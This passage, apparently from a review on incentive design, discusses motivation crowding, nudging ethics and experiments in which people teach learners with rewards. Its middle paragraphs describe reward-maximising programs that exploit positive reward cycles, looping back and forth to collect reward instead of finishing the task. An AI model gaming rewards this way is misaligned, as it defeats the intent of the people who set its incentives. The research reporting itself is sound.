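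Psychologists call the first effect *motivation crowding*, in which an outside reward displaces a person's own reason for acting. In a 1999 review of 128 experiments, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan found that people who expected a tangible reward for an interesting activity tended to spend less time on it once the reward ended. Praise tended to have the opposite effect. If this applies to the child on the grid, paying him to come home could make home less attractive, and his parents would have to keep paying for something he might have come to enjoy.

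Rewards don't always crowd out other motives. After earning a badge, the Stack Overflow users returned roughly to their old level of voting, as expected if the reward had simply added to their existing motivation. People on Mechanical Turk mostly work for money already, so a payment has less motivation to displace. Huang, Zhang and colleagues cite experiments there by Mason and Watts, who found that higher pay led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. The additive assumption is safer where people already expect payment than where they act from duty or enjoyment.

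### Rewards as messages

The day-care parents may have read the fine as information. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found that people who give rewards often intend them as information too. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, they contrast two kinds of learner. One tries to collect as much reward as possible, like the agent in policy teaching. The other treats each reward as a hint about what the teacher wants and infers the target policy from the hints.

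The difference shows up in *positive reward cycles*, where a learner can gain reward overall by repeating a loop, like the simulated cyclist who rode in circles. Suppose an owner wants a dog to walk a four-step path to the house, and gives it one biscuit for each correct step. A dog that takes biscuits as hints will learn the route. For a dog that maximises reward with a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the house is worth 3.4 biscuits, but stepping forwards and backwards forever is worth 5.3. The owner could prevent this by rewarding only the last step, or by punishing each backward step as much as a forward step is rewarded.

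In the first experiment, 39 people saw a cartoon dog make each possible move on a three-by-three grid, and responded with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. The dog was supposed to follow a path to the house and stay out of the garden. Thirty-six people gave feedback that contained at least one positive cycle, even by their own judgement of which treats would make up for which punishments. Another 80 people did the same task with either purely physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, or purely verbal feedback. The results were similar, so people seem to use even physical rewards and punishments to communicate.

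The teachers might have removed the cycles once they saw the dog improve. In a second set of experiments, the dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever the teacher did. People gradually reduced their rewards for the intermediate steps but never stopped giving them. After seven perfect days, the total reward for one long cycle was no longer clearly above zero, although shorter cycles could still have given a positive total.

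In the third set of experiments, each with 180 participants, people taught programs that really learned from their feedback. Simulated teachers could train every program by rewarding it mainly for reaching the house, so the task was possible. The human teachers easily trained the programs that treated rewards as hints. They also got the reward-maximising programs to stay on the path, but often couldn't get them to enter the house, because the programs kept walking back and forth to collect more rewards. The teachers didn't respond by cutting the rewards on the path. The programs that planned ahead were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding these loops. Results were similar when the learner looked like a child instead of a dog.

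This is strong evidence about how people give rewards in a simple task, because the pattern held across several designs. It doesn't show how real children or dogs interpret those rewards. For environment design, the pattern means that a person who sets incentives by intuition may choose ones that work only on a cooperative learner. The linear program for policy teaching avoids this problem because it requires the target policy to earn the agent more than every alternative, including walking in circles. But if the agent is a person who reads rewards as messages, the cheapest incentive may not be the clearest. For example, a single large payment for reaching home gives a child no hint about which way to walk.

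### Does the agent have to consent?

People may never find out that a designer has arranged their surroundings to influence them. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), object to influence that works through flaws in how people decide. People keep all their options but lose some control over their own judgement, because somebody else's aims have shaped it. If the designer tried to persuade them with reasons instead, they could examine and reject those reasons.

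In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend arrangements that steer people but let them easily choose differently. They point out that some arrangement is unavoidable, since a cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at the front. As a safeguard, they say a government shouldn't use a method it would be unwilling to defend in public. Their definition of a nudge excludes significant changes to economic incentives, so it wouldn't cover most of the bonuses in policy teaching, or large payments of the kind Yu and Ho call action nudges.

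The reply that the agent keeps its choices works well for an open offer of a bonus, because a child who turns it down can do what he did before. It works less well for the locked park gate, which left the child worse off. It also doesn't address a separate worry about elicitation, which is that a person can decline to answer a question about their preferences but can't easily avoid revealing them to a designer who changes a website and watches what they do.

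Biased agents weaken the reply further, because it depends on people's choices showing what they want. Somebody who takes 10 dollars today over 11 tomorrow has chosen freely, but a hundred days earlier they would have chosen to wait the extra day for 11. A shop that profits from this change in preference has the customer's agreement today but goes against their earlier plan. Yu and Ho suggest limiting the changes a designer may make, to protect people when the designer's aims conflict with theirs. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide which of the customer's two preferences to protect.
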